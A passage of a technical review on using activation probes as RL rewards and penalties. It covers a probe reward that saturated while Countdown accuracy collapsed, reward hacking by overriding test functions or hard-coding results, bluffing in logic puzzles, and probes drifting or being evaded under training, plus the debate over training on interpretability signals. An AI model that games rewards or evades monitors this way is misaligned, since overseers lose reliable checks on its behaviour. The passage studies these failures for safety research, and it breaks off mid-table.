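The 8B probe is the clearest example of the problem. It was more accurate than the 1.7B probe on held-out answers, with a macro-F1 of 0.864, but it trained a worse policy. At step 800, every response in its eight groups had a reward above 0.95, and the standard deviation within a group averaged 0.0005. One of the policy's answers consisted partly of repeated markers like those that open an assistant's turn, and GPT-4o scored it zero.

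The researchers suggest that the larger probe trained a worse policy because its rewards were saturated and so barely distinguished one response from another. Their training method, GRPO, would make this worse in its usual form, because it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which magnifies tiny differences. But training could also have caused the saturation, if the policy had found a kind of text that the probe scores near 1 regardless of quality. Rewards from an earlier checkpoint would show whether the saturation or the worse policy came first, but the paper reports rewards only for step 800.

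## Training runs checked against exact answers

A program that checks arithmetic or runs unit tests does not share a probe's mistakes, as a language-model judge may. On tasks with such checks, researchers can compute the calibration gap at every step of training. In the clearest such experiment, the probe ranked answers almost perfectly, yet accuracy collapsed when its score became the reward. Probe penalties in a coding task have had mixed results, depending on the probe's training data and the strength of the penalty.

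### A near-perfect probe as the only reward

In the arithmetic game Countdown, a model gets three or four small integers and must write an equation that uses each one exactly once and equals a given target. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) uses this game to study Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The paper is a Stanford course report without peer review, but it has exact labels and includes enough figures to follow the calibration gap.

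They began with a version of the model that had already been trained on worked examples and solved about 29% of problems. A hundred steps of reinforcement learning, with the exact checker as the reward, raised this to about 55%. They then fitted a logistic regression to the improved model's activations at the token that closes the reasoning, just before the answer. This probe predicts whether the answer will be correct.

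On 406 held-out problems, the probe's AUROC was 0.98. It also ranked different answers to the same problem well, as a reward probe must, with an average per-problem AUROC of 0.927. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%. When the model gave only the highest-scoring half of its answers, 98% were right.

Yeung and Ramaswamy then made the probe's score the entire reward in two runs of 100 steps. Run A started from the improved model, and run B from the earlier version. The exact checker still graded the answers, but its grades did not affect training.

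| Step | Run A: score | Run A: accuracy | Run A: gap | Run B: score | Run B: accuracy | Run B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.452 | 0.572 | −0.120 | 0.471 | 0.298 | +0.173 |
| 20 | 0.561 | 0.582 | −0.021 | 0.863 | 0.190 | +0.674 |
| 30 | 0.553 | 0.525 | +0.028 | 0.925 | 0.207 | +0.718 |
| 40 | 0.687 | 0.528 | +0.159 | 0.957 | 0.215 | +0.741 |
| 60 | 0.947 | 0.385 | +0.561 | 0.990 | 0.203 | +0.786 |
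| 99 | 0.991 | 0.321 | +0.671 | 0.990 | 0.166 | +0.824 |

In both runs the mean score rose to 0.99, while accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.32 in run A and from 0.30 to 0.17 in run B. Someone watching only the rewards would have concluded that nearly every answer was correct.

Before the first update, the scores were already too low by 0.12 in run A and too high by 0.17 in run B. This error doesn't affect AUROC, which was high, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Part of the error comes from the balanced training set, which makes the scores slightly too low for a policy that is right 57% of the time and too high for one that is right 30% of the time. But in run A this could account for at most 0.07 of the gap, even if the probe's scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones at all.

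The accuracy column may also be too high. The checker gives 0.1 to an answer that is well formed but wrong, and the logged averages may include this credit, although the report doesn't say so. If they do, and every wrong answer was well formed, removing the credit lowers the final values from 0.321 and 0.166 to 0.246 and 0.073. In a separate evaluation, the two final models had similar accuracies of 0.236 and 0.073. With the credit removed, the gaps would be about −0.07 and +0.25 at the start, and about +0.75 and +0.92 at the end.

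In run A, the gap between the mean score and the logged accuracy passed through zero between steps 20 and 30, as the mean score went from too low to much too high. A gap near zero at one step is therefore weak evidence that a probe is calibrated.

### What the policy learned to write

Yeung and Ramaswamy explain the failure by a style of writing. They counted seven markers of structured reasoning in the text, such as "let me", "step by step", numbered steps and words like "verified". They compared run B's final model with the model trained on the exact checker, using 8,000 answers from each:

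| | Trained on the exact checker | After run B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60.7% | 7.7% |
| Mean number of markers, out of 7 | 2.00 | 4.32 |
| Answers with three or more markers | 15.1% | 100% |
| Wrong answers with three or more markers | 12.5% | 100% |
| Correlation between markers and correctness | 0.32 | 0.03 |

Before run B, answers with more markers were more often correct. After it, every answer had at least three markers, correct or not, so the markers no longer gave any useful information about correctness. In one case the model had to reach 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68. It opened with "Let me analyze this step by step" and submitted (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84. This resembles the invented closing line in the section on theory, except that here the policy's answers also got worse.

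The counts show that the style spread, but not that the probe rewarded it. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about 10% of the variance in correctness, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.98 must have used much more than these markers. The counts also imply that, before run B, answers with three or more markers were right about 67% of the time and other answers about 60%. Run B also did not start from the model in the middle column, which weakens the comparison. A direct test would add the markers to wrong solutions, pass them through an unchanged model and see whether the probe's scores rise.

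The probe's position is a simpler explanation for part of the failure. A language model processes text from left to right, and the probe reads the activation at the token that closes the reasoning, so its score can't depend on anything written afterwards. For the same reasoning, the policy therefore earned the same reward whether the equation it submitted was right or wrong. The number of answers it wrote after the reasoning couldn't affect the reward either. Yeung and Ramaswamy describe run A's habit of writing many answers and run B's habit of writing one as opposite ways to exploit the probe, but neither habit could have earned any reward by itself.

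Changes in the activations may also have contributed to the final gaps. The report says that the score came from a "frozen reference model", but the researchers reloaded this model from the latest checkpoint in each round, so the probe read activations from a only slightly older version of the model being trained. Scoring the same texts with a model that stayed frozen throughout would have shown how much these changes contributed.

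### Did the probe's direction become causal?

Yeung and Ramaswamy believe that training did change the activations in an important way. A probe's weight vector is a direction in activation space, and a direction can predict correctness without affecting what the model writes, as a barometer predicts rain without causing it. They claim that this was true of the probe's direction before training, and that optimising the score made it partly causal.

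To test this, they added a multiple of the direction to the activation at the closing token and let the model continue with its answer. As a control, they did the same with a random direction of equal length. The table gives accuracy with the probe's direction minus accuracy with the random one, before and after run A:

| Strength | Before run A | After run A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.072 | +0.041 |
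| 1.0 | +0.021 | +0.083 |
| 2.0 | −0.031 | −0.052 |

The claim rests on the value of +0.083. It is the difference between accuracies of 0.253 and 0.170, measured on 97 partial solutions. With independent samples of that size, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.253 \times 0.747}{97} + \frac{0.170 \times 0.830}{97}} \approx 0.058,$$

so the effect is only about 1.4 standard errors from zero. The two accuracies don't correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 97, but they do out of 194, so the researchers may have sampled two continuations per partial solution. Even if all 194 were independent, the difference would be two standard errors, and it is the largest of three.

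The effect of +0.083 would not be surprising even if nothing had changed. The researchers call it real because it lies outside the range of the results before training, −0.07 to +0.02, but that range comes from three measurements that each have a standard error of about 0.07. Most of the difference also comes from the control, a random direction that lowered accuracy by nearly seven points from the 0.237 measured with no steering. The probe's direction raised accuracy by less than two points.

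One more control used the direction of another probe that predicts correctness but played no part in the reward. It had an effect of −0.015 at the same strength. This differs from +0.083 by only slightly more than one standard error, so the experiment leaves open whether the rewarded probe's direction became causal. A few thousand continuations would be enough to find out.

### Designs that limit the probe's influence

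Yeung and Ramaswamy proposed three ways to use the probe in training without making it the whole reward. They tested two, each for 100 steps, starting from the same model as run B.

One design multiplies the probe's score by the checker's grade, so a wrong answer can earn at most 0.1, however high its score. First answers were correct 61.1% of the time, compared with 58.3% for training on the checker alone. The 2.8-point gain is not significant with one answer counted per problem (p ≈ 0.18). So the probe did no harm in this role. Some incentive to exploit the probe remains, because the wrong answer with the highest score still earns more than other wrong answers to the same problem, but the cap keeps this incentive small.

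In another design, the policy makes eight attempts at each problem, and only the four with the highest scores contribute to the update. The checker alone determines their reward. Accuracy was 59.8%, again not a significant gain. The average number of answers per attempt fell from 1.83 to 0.91, which means that at least 9% of attempts contained no answer. The researchers nonetheless describe the new style as committing early and getting the answer right.

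The design they didn't test uses the probe only as a baseline. With $r_i$ as the checker's grade for answer $i$ and $s_j$ as the score of answer $j$, the advantage becomes

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} s_j.$$

The scores of the other answers don't depend on answer $i$, so they don't change the expected update. If all the scores are 0.3 too high, every advantage is 0.3 too low, which makes the updates noisier but doesn't favour any kind of answer. This argument is sound, but the researchers wrote the code and did not train a model with it.

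The paper concludes that results improve as the policy has less "gradient access" to the probe. But no design differentiates through the probe, and a plainer difference is that both designs that worked kept the exact checker in the reward, while the one that failed did not. The experiments therefore can't show whether limiting the probe would be enough on a task without a checker.

Selecting by an internal score is not safe in general either. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* (2026), a workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this in simulation on a robot policy called Octo-Base. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some of the features were associated with success in a small pilot. The robot then chose the candidate action sequence with the highest feature reward, without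 any training.

Choosing actions by the feature reward raised that reward far above its level for random choices, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as when actions were chosen at random or by random features. The unmodified policy succeeded in all four, and the researchers' sampling procedure without reranking succeeded in three. Four episodes are too few to show that choosing by the feature reward made the robot worse, but the higher reward brought no visible benefit. There was no training, so the policy can't have learned to exploit the features. More likely, the features never distinguished good candidate actions from bad ones. The study concerns the feature reward's usefulness as a reward rather than its calibration, because it was not a probability.

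### Why the Gemma run turned out differently

Prasad and colleagues also trained on probe scores, and their policy's success rate tripled. The two experiments differ in nearly every respect that could matter:

| | Countdown | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.5 billion parameters | 12 billion parameters |
| Probe | Linear | Attention probe with 32 heads |
| Input to the probe | One token, before the answer | The whole correction or retraction |
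| Model that supplies activations | Latest checkpoint | Original model |
| KL weight | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| Other checks in the reward | None | Legibility, substance, action and ratio |
| Judge of success | Exact checker | Gemini, which also supplied the labels |

The probe's input is probably one of the most important differences. The Gemma probes took activations from the text they were grading, so a false statement could in principle lower the score. In Countdown, the final answer could not affect the score. The frozen reading also gave the Gemma policy no reward for shifting its activations. Legibility checks would probably have mattered less, because run B's answers were readable and well formed.

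The outcomes may also differ less than they appear to, because the calibration gap in the Gemma run is unknown and a policy can improve while its scores rise much faster than its performance.

No experiment has changed these factors one at a time. Doing so on Countdown would be inexpensive, since Yeung and Ramaswamy spent about $185 on both runs and their evaluation. Repeating run A with the original model's activations, and again with the probe applied to the end of the answer, would test two of the main explanations. Yeung and Ramaswamy also fitted a probe to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where it ranked answers almost as well (AUROC 0.974), but they did not use it as a reward, so the effect of model size is unknown.

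### Probe penalties in a coding task

A probe can also lower a reward from another source when it detects bad behaviour. *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) tested this on programming problems with a loophole. The model, Qwen3-4B, earned 3 points when its code passed the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. But it could pass without solving the problem by defining its own version of the function that runs the tests, which is a form of reward hacking. The researchers still had the original tests, so they could tell exactly which answers were hacks. Without any countermeasure, the model discovered the loophole in every run, usually within 80 to 100 steps.

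The researchers trained a logistic probe to recognise hacks, using answers from models that had already learned the loophole. Before the training runs, the probe had an AUROC of 0.99. They set its threshold to flag 5% of honest answers and took 3 points off any flagged answer. The penalty worked in all three runs, none of which had more than three hacks.

Yet the probe classified only 80% of answers correctly during these runs. Almost none of the roughly 51,000 answers in each run were hacks, so nearly all the mistakes must have been false alarms. The probe was therefore flagging about 20% of honest answers, four times the intended rate. Honest code's scores had evidently risen relative to the threshold, even though the probe still served its purpose.

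The researchers also used the exact labels to simulate a monitor that is wrong at random 10% of the time. One of three runs with this monitor learned to hack, while none did with the probe, even though the probe is less accurate. The researchers suggest that this is because the probe detects precursors of hacking, but a difference of one run in three could easily be chance. When they discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them, one of three runs with the probe also learned to hack.

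In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) repeated the test with ten runs per setup and 400 steps instead of 200. They trained their standard probe on other datasets related to reward hacking, without examples of this loophole. When they used this probe as a penalty, the model still learned to hack in most runs, and its coding performance ended slightly below that of the untrained model. This result is much less favourable than the one from 2025.

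They also separated the two sources of error by comparing the current reading, which determined the penalty, with a frozen reading of the same texts. They call the difference representation drift. In the penalised runs, the policy first learned to write hacks that the probe scored too low even with the original activations. The activations shifted only later, when hacking was already common. The drift averaged −0.24 (95% interval −0.37 to −0.12), so the probe scored the same text much lower than it had before.

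These updates did not differentiate through the probe, yet the activations still shifted substantially under an ordinary penalty. It is unclear whether the penalty caused the shift, because training on many hacks may change how a model represents hacking even without a probe in the reward. But runs that discarded flagged answers showed no drift, although some of them also learned to hack, which suggests that the penalty was at least part of the cause.

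Training the probe on hacks from the task itself improved the result. Wong and colleagues trained a probe on outputs from three runs without a penalty. When they repeated those runs with the probe's penalty, none learned to hack and the average drift was zero. In seven runs with other random seeds, the probe also suppressed hacking, but the drift was −0.32. The favourable result from 2025 fits this pattern, since that probe was also trained on hacks of the same kind.

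So a probe can keep preventing a behaviour while its scores lose their original meaning. The shift isn't necessarily a sign of evasion, because the policy loses 3 points for each false alarm and so also gains by lowering the scores of honest code. Either way, anyone who read these scores as probabilities of hacking would be misled.

Weak penalties caused little drift but failed to stop the hacking, while strong ones suppressed it more often but caused more drift. A penalty proportional to the score is the setup most like a feature reward. When this penalty had twice the weight of the reward for correct code, 40% of runs collapsed into writing only incorrect answers, which the researchers count as a way of exploiting the probe.

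Accuracy before training did not predict which monitors would work. Simulated monitors that were wrong at random 10% or 30% of the time did at least as well as the standard probe, even where the probe started out just as accurate or more so. A probe's errors are concentrated in particular kinds of text, and training can make those kinds more common, whereas random errors are equally common in every kind of text, so the policy can't increase them by changing what it writes.

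The experiments also support the worry that judges share errors, so a second judge can miss much of what the first one misses. Wong and colleagues trained some policies with a penalty from a language-model judge, Qwen3 235B. In the first three of these runs, the judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other language models, which were not used in training, fell by 30 to 34% on the same answers.

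Probes have little practical value on tasks like these. Penalties based on the exact tests eliminated hacking in the 2025 experiments, and the resulting models solved more problems than models trained without the loophole. Probes are needed where no such test exists, but Wong and colleagues had mixed results in that setting. In a medical task, the model earned partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. The standard probe penalty made no difference, but discarding flagged answers, combined with a lower threshold and easier questions, reduced this behaviour by 22 points, to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward.

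The same changes helped little when the model wrote biographies and could get more reward by inventing details. This task is the closest to the Gemma experiment because the probe was meant to detect hallucinations. The probe caught 68% of the hallucinations in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared as the model learned to invent facts.

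## Old and refitted probes compared after training

In the biography task, Wong and colleagues' probe missed most of the hallucinations that appeared during training. The trained model's activations may no longer distinguish invented details from true ones, or they may still do so in a way that the old probe's weights don't match. Researchers can tell these cases apart by fitting a new probe to the trained model.

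### How the comparison works

They run the original probe on the trained model's activations and collect fresh labels from a source other than the probe. They then fit a new probe of the same kind to some of the labelled cases and test both probes on the rest.

| Old probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The old reading is still valid |
| Fails | Works | The information is present, but the old weights are out of date |
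| Fails | Fails | The information is gone, or this kind of probe can no longer read it |
| Works | Fails | The new probe had too few labels |

The last row follows because refitting could have produced the old weights. Testing a probe fitted to the original model with the same number of labels can help rule out a shortage of labels in the third row also.

Between the old probe and a full refit there are two cheaper repairs. Let $w_0$ and $b_0$ be the old weights and bias, and $z$ the trained model's activations:

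| Repair | Score | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | $\sigma(w_0^\top z + b_0)$ | Nothing |
| Recentring | $\sigma(w_0^\top z + b_1)$ | The cut-off |
| Platt scaling | $\sigma(a_1 w_0^\top z + b_1)$ | The cut-off and the spread |
| Refitting | $\sigma(w_1^\top z + b_1)$ | The direction as well |

Recentring and Platt scaling (with a positive $a_1$) keep the order of the scores, so only refitting can raise the AUROC. Recentring needs few labels because it estimates one number, whereas refitting estimates thousands of weights. Comparing only the first and last rows can't show how much of the damage a new cut-off would have repaired.

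A successful refit shows only that a classifier can recover the label from the activations. The model may not use that information when it answers.

### A probe that played no part in training

*Honesty Is a Race* gives the clearest example of an old probe reading going out of date. The task is a logic puzzle in which the model is given facts, rules and a goal, and must say whether the goal follows. The model gets a fixed reward for answering "derivable", even without a proof. It gets a reward for "underivable" only if it also lists everything that does follow and a checker accepts the list. If the reward for "underivable" is too low, the model learns to answer "derivable" to everything, which the researchers call bluffing.

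This reward did not use a probe. The researchers fitted a logistic probe to the activations of the model before reinforcement learning, at the last token of the puzzle, and applied it unchanged to the trained models. The probe predicts whether the goal is derivable, not what the model will answer. They also fitted a new probe to each trained model, using 70% of 800 puzzles for fitting and the rest for testing.

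The old probe was 99% accurate on the original model. In the run with the lowest reward for honest answers, mentioned in the first section, its accuracy fell to 50.8% (122 of 240 test puzzles), although its AUROC was still 0.916. A refitted probe reached 97.5% accuracy. Other runs of the same model show how closely the old probe's accuracy follows the model's behaviour. The payoff ratio here is the expected reward for attempting an honest answer divided by the reward for a bluff, at the start of training.

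| Payoff ratio | Underivable puzzles answered honestly | Old probe: accuracy | Old probe: AUROC | Refitted probe: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 50.8% | 0.916 | 97.5% |
| 0.80 | 0% | 64.2% | 0.976 | 97.5% |
| 0.93 | 35% | 87.1% | 0.999 | 98.3% |
| 0.95 | 85% | 95.0% | 0.999 | 98.3% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 99.2% | 1.000 | 99.6% |

A probe's ranking can stay correct after its cut-off stops working. Suppose two derivable puzzles have logits of 22 and 24, and two underivable ones have logits of −14 and −12. The probe classifies a puzzle as derivable if its logit is above zero, so it gets all four right. If training moves the underivable pair to 8 and 10, the probe classifies all four as derivable and gets two wrong. Both derivable puzzles still have higher logits than both underivable ones, so the AUROC is still 1.

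These invented numbers are close to the real ones. In the ten runs where this model ended up bluffing, the mean logit was between +22 and +27 for derivable puzzles and between +2 and +13 for underivable ones. In the runs where it stayed honest, the mean logit for underivable puzzles was between −9 and −18.

Training distorted the old probe's probabilities even more than its verdicts. A logit of +2 gives a score of 0.88, while a logit of +13 gives a score within a few millionths of 1. In the worst run, the old probe classified about 98% of underivable puzzles as derivable. If most of their scores were near 1, the mean score over all puzzles was also near 1, and because only half of the puzzles were derivable, the calibration gap would be close to +0.5. All of this error comes from shifted activations, because the probe reads the puzzle before the model has written anything. If the probe had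 read the same puzzles from a frozen copy of the model, the scores would have been exactly the same as before training.

Would a new cut-off have been enough? The paper doesn't report that accuracy, but one can estimate it. If the logits in each class are roughly normal with the same spread, and the classes are equally common, the best possible accuracy with a single cut-off is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

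where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.916 gives about 84%. So in the worst run, recentring would have recovered most of the loss, and the remaining 14 points or so required a new direction. Part of this depends on the layer. The researchers had chosen layer 27 because the probe was most accurate there before training, but after the same run the old probe at layer 25 still had an AUROC of 0.990.

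The refitted probes support the researchers' conclusion that a bluffing model still represents the truth. If a model answers "derivable" to everything, a probe can't use its planned answer to tell the two classes apart, so a refitted probe with 97.5% accuracy must be using other information that does.

The old probe's results are harder to interpret. Before training, the model answered almost every puzzle correctly, so the truth and the planned answer nearly always agreed. A probe fitted to that model couldn't tell them apart, and its weights may have reflected both. This would explain why scores on the underivable puzzles moved so far once the model planned to call them derivable, and why they still stayed below scores on the derivable ones. It would also explain the intermediate accuracy of 87.1% in the run that ended 35% honest. If this is right, fitting the original probe to puzzles that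 the model sometimes got wrong would have made it more stable.

The drift can't be a response to pressure on the probe, since there was none. It also appeared in control runs that rewarded honest answers at random, regardless of whether they were valid. On a harder version of the puzzles, six more runs collapsed. In those runs, the old probe was 51% to 66% accurate, compared with 88% to 90% for refitted probes. If this probe had been used as a penalty, an accuracy of 51% after training would not have been enough to conclude that the model had learned to evade it. That conclusion requires a comparison run that leaves the probe out of the reward.

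### Toxicity probes in two kinds of loss

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, put probes into the training objective and included comparison runs without them. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small model without safety training, respond to toxic online comments. A separate text classifier labelled each response as toxic or not. Each probe was a logistic regression on the response's average activation at one layer, fitted to 500 responses.

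In one setup, the model learned to predict toxic comments, and the loss included a penalty equal to the probe's score:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \lambda\, s_\theta, \qquad \lambda = 1.$$

The gradient flowed through the probe, so training put direct pressure on the activations. The other setup used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. The original model generated five responses to each of 10,000 prompts. The response with the lowest probe score became the preferred one, and the response with the highest became the rejected one. The comparison run used the text classifier to choose the pairs.

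After training, the researchers measured the AUROC of the old probes used in training, the old probes they had held out, and refitted probes. The original model's responses were toxic 22% to 23% of the time.

| Training | Toxic responses | Old probes, used | Old probes, held out | Refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
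| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Preferences from text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preferences from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

(In the top row, the 0.974 belongs to probes that had no influence on that run.)

In the supervised run with one probe, the AUROC of the probe in the loss fell to 0.942, while refitted probes reached 0.973. This fits the pattern of an outdated probe, but the effect is small and the study used one random seed. Toxicity rates come from 100 prompts, so the penalty's apparent benefit is a difference of three responses. If the researchers also tested the probes on about 100 responses, each AUROC has a standard error of 0.02 to 0.03, as large as most of the differences between the supervised runs.

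Wehner and Fritz suggest that the penalty lowered the scores of both toxic and harmless text without changing their order, so a lower cut-off would restore much of the accuracy. This is plausible because the penalty applied the probe to an activation averaged over the whole batch, which put no particular pressure on the order of texts within the batch. But the paper reports neither accuracy at the old cut-off nor any calibration measure, so the explanation is untested.

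In the preference runs, probes ranked responses best when probes had chosen the pairs and worst when the text classifier had, which is the opposite of what critics of this kind of training would expect. The researchers think that preference training with a probe encourages the model to preserve the features that the probe detects. I don't think the method or its loss formula supports this, because the loss contains only the probabilities of the two texts. The probe used the original model's activations to choose the pairs before training began, and after that the model received no more information about the probe than about the classifier.

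 The ten-probe run may simply have selected texts that changed the activations less.

The low values in the classifier run probably have a simpler cause, a shortage of labels. The refitted probes did worse than the held-out old ones (0.770 against 0.866), which suggests they had too few examples to fit. Only 11% of that model's responses were toxic, so 500 responses would contain about 55 toxic examples for fitting. A test on 100 responses would contain about 11, which gives standard errors of 0.07 to 0.09. This problem will recur wherever training succeeds, because the more training suppresses a behaviour, the fewer examples remain for checking the probe.

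### Drift in a coding task

In *The Obfuscation Atlas*, Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) studied a coding task in which the model could see the test for its program and pass it by hard-coding the expected result. They varied the weights of the KL penalty and of a probe penalty on deceptive answers. Across four models, raising either weight made an honest final policy more likely. When both weights were high enough, honest policies passed the tests as often as policies trained without an incentive to cheat.

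The KL penalty helped here because the original model seldom wrote dishonest answers of this kind, so the penalty for writing them was large. In a task where the original model already misbehaves often, the same penalty would do much less to prevent misbehavior.

Probes also drifted in runs with no probe penalty. The AUROC of general deception probes, fitted to examples from other tasks, fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. This drift was worse than in the logic puzzles, where the scores kept their order. An AUROC below 0.5 means honest answers tended to score as more deceptive than hard-coded ones, and changing the cut-off cannot fix that. But a probe fitted to examples from the coding task reached an AUROC of 1.00 on the trained model.

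General deception probes also did badly when fitted after training, so the new probe needed labels from the right task as well as fresh activations. This may be because hard-coding no longer resembled other kinds of deception in the model's activations. The share of the models' responses that endorsed hard-coding as acceptable rose from 10–40% to 45–65% during training. If so, probes for deception and for hard-coding would be measuring different things, even though their labels had agreed before.

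Adding the probe penalty did not increase the drift. Wong and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since their penalised runs drifted while runs that discarded flagged answers did not. The results could both be right, because one study measured drift by the ranking of answers and the other by the average change in score on the same text, and they used different probes. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta and Jenner (2025) tested a more extreme case by explicitly rewarding models for harmful answers that a probe missed. About 30% of the effect remained when the original and trained models processed identical texts, so most of it came from changes in what the models wrote. Wehner and Fritz note that attention-based probes were much more robust than standard linear ones in that study.

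### The dispute over training on internal signals

These experiments bear on a dispute about whether to train on probes. Critics want to keep interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as an independent test of whether the model is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026), argues that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz calls such training "the most forbidden technique". *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) applies the objection to Goodfire and warns that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it.

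The collapse on Countdown shows how badly a probe can fail as a reward, but it is less informative about whether a new probe would still work afterwards. The evidence so far favours a weaker version of the objection. Training on a probe can make that probe unreliable, but refitted probes did well in the toxicity experiments with probes and in the coding task. Ordinary reinforcement learning also made old probes useless in the logic puzzles and the coding task, which contradicts the objection's implication that a probe stays trustworthy if nobody trains on it.

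Byrnes accepts the objection for language models unless interpretability becomes good enough to detect every bad thought. But he argues that a different design could avoid the most direct form of the problem. In his account, the human brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them using different signals. A reward can therefore depend on what someone believes without directly changing those beliefs. In a later correction, he added that if a form of deception that the detector misses arises by chance, the reward will still reinforce it.

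Language models lack this separation, so in the logic puzzles, a reward for answers alone changed the activations that the probe used to read the truth. Running a reward probe on a frozen copy of the model restores part of the separation, though Byrnes's correction still applies to texts that the copy overrates. The copy's activations are also of limited use for auditing the trained model, because the trained model's own activations may have changed.

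Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argues for testing these methods before ruling them out. All training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle to allow measures based on outputs but forbid those based on internals. Some goals, such as doing the right thing for the right reason, may be easier to specify using internals. He expects an intervention to hold if the desired behaviour is easier to learn than a way around the intervention. The difference between the Gemma and Countdown runs is consistent with this but doesn't test it.

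Nanda worries more about refitting a probe every hundred steps and continuing to train on it than about training on a fixed probe. He thinks that one can probably fit another probe after training with a fixed one, but that repeated refitting puts pressure on the model to become unreadable to any probe of that kind. A commenter objected that if one refit succeeds, there is no obvious reason why the next should fail. Nanda replied that each round adds pressure against being readable at all. Taufeeque and colleagues found that refitting during training had little effect on how often policies ended up honest, but this result doesn't show whether the final models were harder to probe. Refitting a probe that is used only for measurement, and not as a reward, adds no pressure on the model to become unreadable.

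Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* acknowledges that differentiating through a probe in a simple way teaches the model to fool the probe. The company proposes using one set of interpretability techniques for training and another for testing. It also cites the Gemma probes' success on the trained policy's activations, though that test checked only the probes' ranking.

The proposed division depends on how independent the two sets of probes are. Wehner and Fritz's probes had quite different weights, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25 (identical directions would give 1), but were all trained on labels from the same classifier. A held-out probe of this kind can detect that training has changed the activations along one particular direction, but it can't detect errors in the labels. The language-model judges in Wong and colleagues' experiments also shared errors.

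Refitting a probe requires labels, so it cannot replace an independent test where labels are unavailable. A checker could label the logic puzzles, a classifier could label toxic text, and a program could identify hard-coded answers. Critics mostly want to reserve interpretability for problems where nobody can reliably label the trained model's behaviour, such as a model that conceals its aims. An old probe for concealment could drift as far as the one in the logic puzzles, and without labels researchers could not measure or correct the drift.

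## Rewards from a model's own confidence and from learned reward models

Only a handful of published training runs use probes as rewards. Researchers have much more experience with two other signals that are supposed to track quality: a model's confidence in its own text and the output of reward models trained on human preferences. A confidence reward resembles a probe's current reading because the score for a given text changes with the policy, while a fixed reward model is closer to a frozen reading.

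### Self-certainty and entropy

At each position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary $V$. Confidence rewards measure how concentrated these probabilities are. Write $p_t$ for the distribution at position $t$ of an answer $y$, and $U$ for the uniform distribution. Two common choices are

$$r_{\text{self-certainty}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t), \qquad r_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} H(p_t),$$

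where $\mathrm{KL}(U \,\|\, p) = -\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_j \log\big(|V|\,p(j)\big)$ and $H(p) = -\sum_j p(j)\log p(j)$. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the values at one position are as follows:

| Next-token probabilities | Self-certainty | Negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | −1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 | −0.94 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | −0.17 |

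The entropy reward can't exceed zero, while self-certainty has no upper limit. Neither formula uses the correct answer or gives a probability of being right. We can therefore check whether these scores rank answers correctly, but calibration is only defined after they are converted to probabilities.

Rewarding agreement between answers is a related method that is easier to analyse. The model answers a question many times, and each answer earns 1 if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what this reward does. If a share $p$ of the samples gives the majority answer, the KL optimum has a share $p'$ with

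$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is the same whether the majority answer is right or wrong. Repeated updates push that answer's share towards 1, so the model ends up always giving the answer it initially gave most often. He et al. call this sharpening and argue that confidence rewards in general have the same effect.

Sharpening raises accuracy if the model's most common answer is usually right. Suppose that on 60 of 100 problems the correct answer is the most common, with 55% of the samples. On the other 40, the correct answer gets 30% and a wrong answer gets 50%. Sharpening then raises accuracy from 45% to 60%. With 30 problems of the first kind and 70 of the second, it lowers accuracy from 37.5% to 30%. The model ends up fully confident in both cases, so its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 40 percentage points in the first and 70 in the second.

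### Early gains

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty as the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with seven answers per problem and a KL weight of 0.005, and compared it with a model rewarded for correct answers. The first two columns are mathematics tests and the last two involve computer code:

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
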